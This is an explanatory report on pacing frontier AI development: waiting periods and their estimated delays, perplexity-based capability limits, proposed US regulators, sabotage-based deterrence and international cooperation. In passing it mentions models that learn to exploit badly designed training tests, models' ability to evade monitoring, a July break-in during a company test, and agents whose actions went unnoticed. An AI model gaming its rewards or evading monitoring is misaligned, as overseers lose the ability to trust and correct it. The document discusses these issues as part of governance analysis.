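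Deciding whether to block a model requires judging whether it is safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over such decisions. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model was.

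### How much time a wait would gain

Anthropic acted without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security and safety work had not progressed enough. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

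The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Waiting periods would cause longer delays if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

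| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Each wait delays developers by less than its full length, because they can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, they would do what takes 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set them back ten days. These delays add up over several generations of models.

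In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that a slower pace might gain a year or two, but all of these estimates are much shorter. They are very uncertain, and because they all depend on one forecasting model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the small effect makes sense, because a short wait cannot slow research much when the previous model is nearly as good.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised that figure to 85 and said the driver should stop. The 14-day waits would total only 84 days even over six generations of models.

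The delay's value depends on how people use the time as well as on its length, which these criticisms address. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the postponement and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. A waiting period would also give evaluators time to examine a model before it started to influence the next one's development. The extra time is useful if the remaining safety problems take weeks to solve, but Lifland expects them to take many years. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks no purely American slowdown can be enough.

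### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that human control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

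Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

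Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. If it improved to one in two, its perplexity would fall to 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. Under a limit, no company could go below a set perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models better.

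Perplexity has an important advantage over the computing limits in the draft prohibition, which weaken as software improves. It measures the result of training, so it would reflect those improvements. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, called perplexity a natural basis for limits, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford critic of a ban), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objected to relying on perplexity because it describes a model after pretraining and misses the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

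That second stage can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

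Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed just as capable. Even honest companies would struggle to compare their numbers, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models assign a passage the same overall probability, but one splits it into 150 tokens and the other into 100, the first could have a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 8. Evaluators could correct for this by measuring loss per letter on a shared text, but that would not stop a company from deliberately making its model score badly.

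His third objection is that the limit might make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for passing a badly designed test may learn to exploit the test instead of doing the task, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

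These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measures. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Deciding where to set the limit is a harder problem. When OpenAI published its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Regulators could therefore measure a model's perplexity precisely and still not know whether the next model would be dangerous.

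In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes more bluntly called OpenAI's plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because Altman and Brockman described the limits as "evolving", and a company could pass each one by showing that its safeguards were sufficient. Whether the plan restrained anyone would depend on who judged the safeguards.

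### Companies or governments in charge

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the writings of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and why the head of the leading company should set the pace of development. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay.

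A slowdown could protect the leading firms. They could afford tests and evaluators that a small competitor could not. If everyone stopped at a limit that only the leaders had reached, they could keep selling their best models without being overtaken. But a capability limit restrains the most advanced company first and gives the others time to catch up, so it could just as easily reduce a leader's advantage. Agreements among competitors to hold back their products can also break competition law. Much depends on whether an independent regulator sets the limit.

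Amodei says leading the field lets Anthropic push other companies towards safer practices, though he admits it also speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz thinks this influence does not justify the speedup, because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place.

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a government regulator, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. The proposals differ in how early the government could act and what it could require.

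| Proposal | Point of intervention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | When the regulator finds a model dangerous | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Before release, because an advanced model would need approval | Approval for release comes after a company has trained the model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | During development, through government evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

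Acting before release is enough when the main danger is customers misusing a model. It helps less against recursive self-improvement, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. The July break-in also happened during a company's own test. The SAFE AI Act deals with these risks best, and would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. But 18 months is a long wait, because METR found in November that AI was already helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast.

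### Deterrence by sabotage

An American law would not restrain China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that rival states would restrain one another without a treaty, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

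Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project. The rival may dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may suffer if it doesn't. Either result threatens the government's survival. The rival knows that the government has reason to stop it, so it has less reason to try. They thought this was already roughly the situation among the great powers, because AI projects are so easy to disrupt.

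A state could begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. If these failed, it could bomb the data centres. To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended making the likely steps clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities. They hoped the threat would make an attack unnecessary, whereas Bostrom's 2002 case for force concerned a country that had already refused to cooperate.

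This works only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. Intelligence agencies can probably find the largest data centres, but progress inside them is much harder to follow. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, so a foreign agency that watched only for larger pretraining runs could miss a big improvement. Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in July, and a rival government would normally know less than the company.

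Sabotage would also have to stop the project without starting a war. A damaged training run can be repeated, and bombing one data centre does not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A state might therefore have to attack repeatedly to have a lasting effect, and each attack on a nuclear-armed country could bring retaliation.

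Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and that an attack would cut that chance to 5% but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it gains nothing by attacking. The rival can make the same calculation and may decide that the threat is a bluff. Deterrence is most believable when the threatened sabotage is limited and carries little risk for the attacker, but a determined rival could keep its project going after limited sabotage.

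The rivals must also agree on the threshold that would justify an attack. A nuclear test is a single event that seismometers can detect from far away, but AI improves gradually. Discussing recursive self-improvement, Amodei describes a broad range between ordinary automation and a model that builds its successor alone. Without an agreed threshold, a government might attack a harmless project or wait until an attack was useless. The capability limits that Altman and Pachocki want could help if both sides accepted the measurements, but that would require much of the cooperation that deterrence is supposed to replace.

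Private companies have discussed sabotage too. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had considered for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. The firm would be deciding to use force, which is normally up to governments, and other states would have good reason to treat the sabotage as an attack by the firm's home country.

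### Cooperation instead of racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to cooperate. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals might go to war to prevent that, and a developer in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the system. They think states face a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side would rather hold back than race if it is confident that the other will hold back too. States would then need to build that confidence, mostly through verification.

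Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, and argue that cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits with much less danger. Deterrence makes more sense in this supporting role because a treaty could define the forbidden activity and give inspectors access, so that states would know what they were threatening to punish.

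The argument for cooperation is sound if governments share this view of the danger, but a leader who expects to control superintelligence and win safely still has a reason to race, as supporters of a ban have also found. Lifland therefore suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This plan would test China's intentions but give up some of the American lead, which Amodei is unwilling to risk on a general pause.

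In September 2026, 22 countries signed a declaration on AI at United Nations meetings, but the United States rejected international governance of it. It had taken the same position a year earlier, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government opposed centralised control of AI by international bodies. The signatories could set their own standards, but they could not slow the leading American companies without help from the United States.

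The United States was more willing to deal directly with China. That autumn, Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. He wants the two countries to coordinate further on safety while the United States continues to restrict exports of advanced chips. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either government how close the other was to superintelligence.
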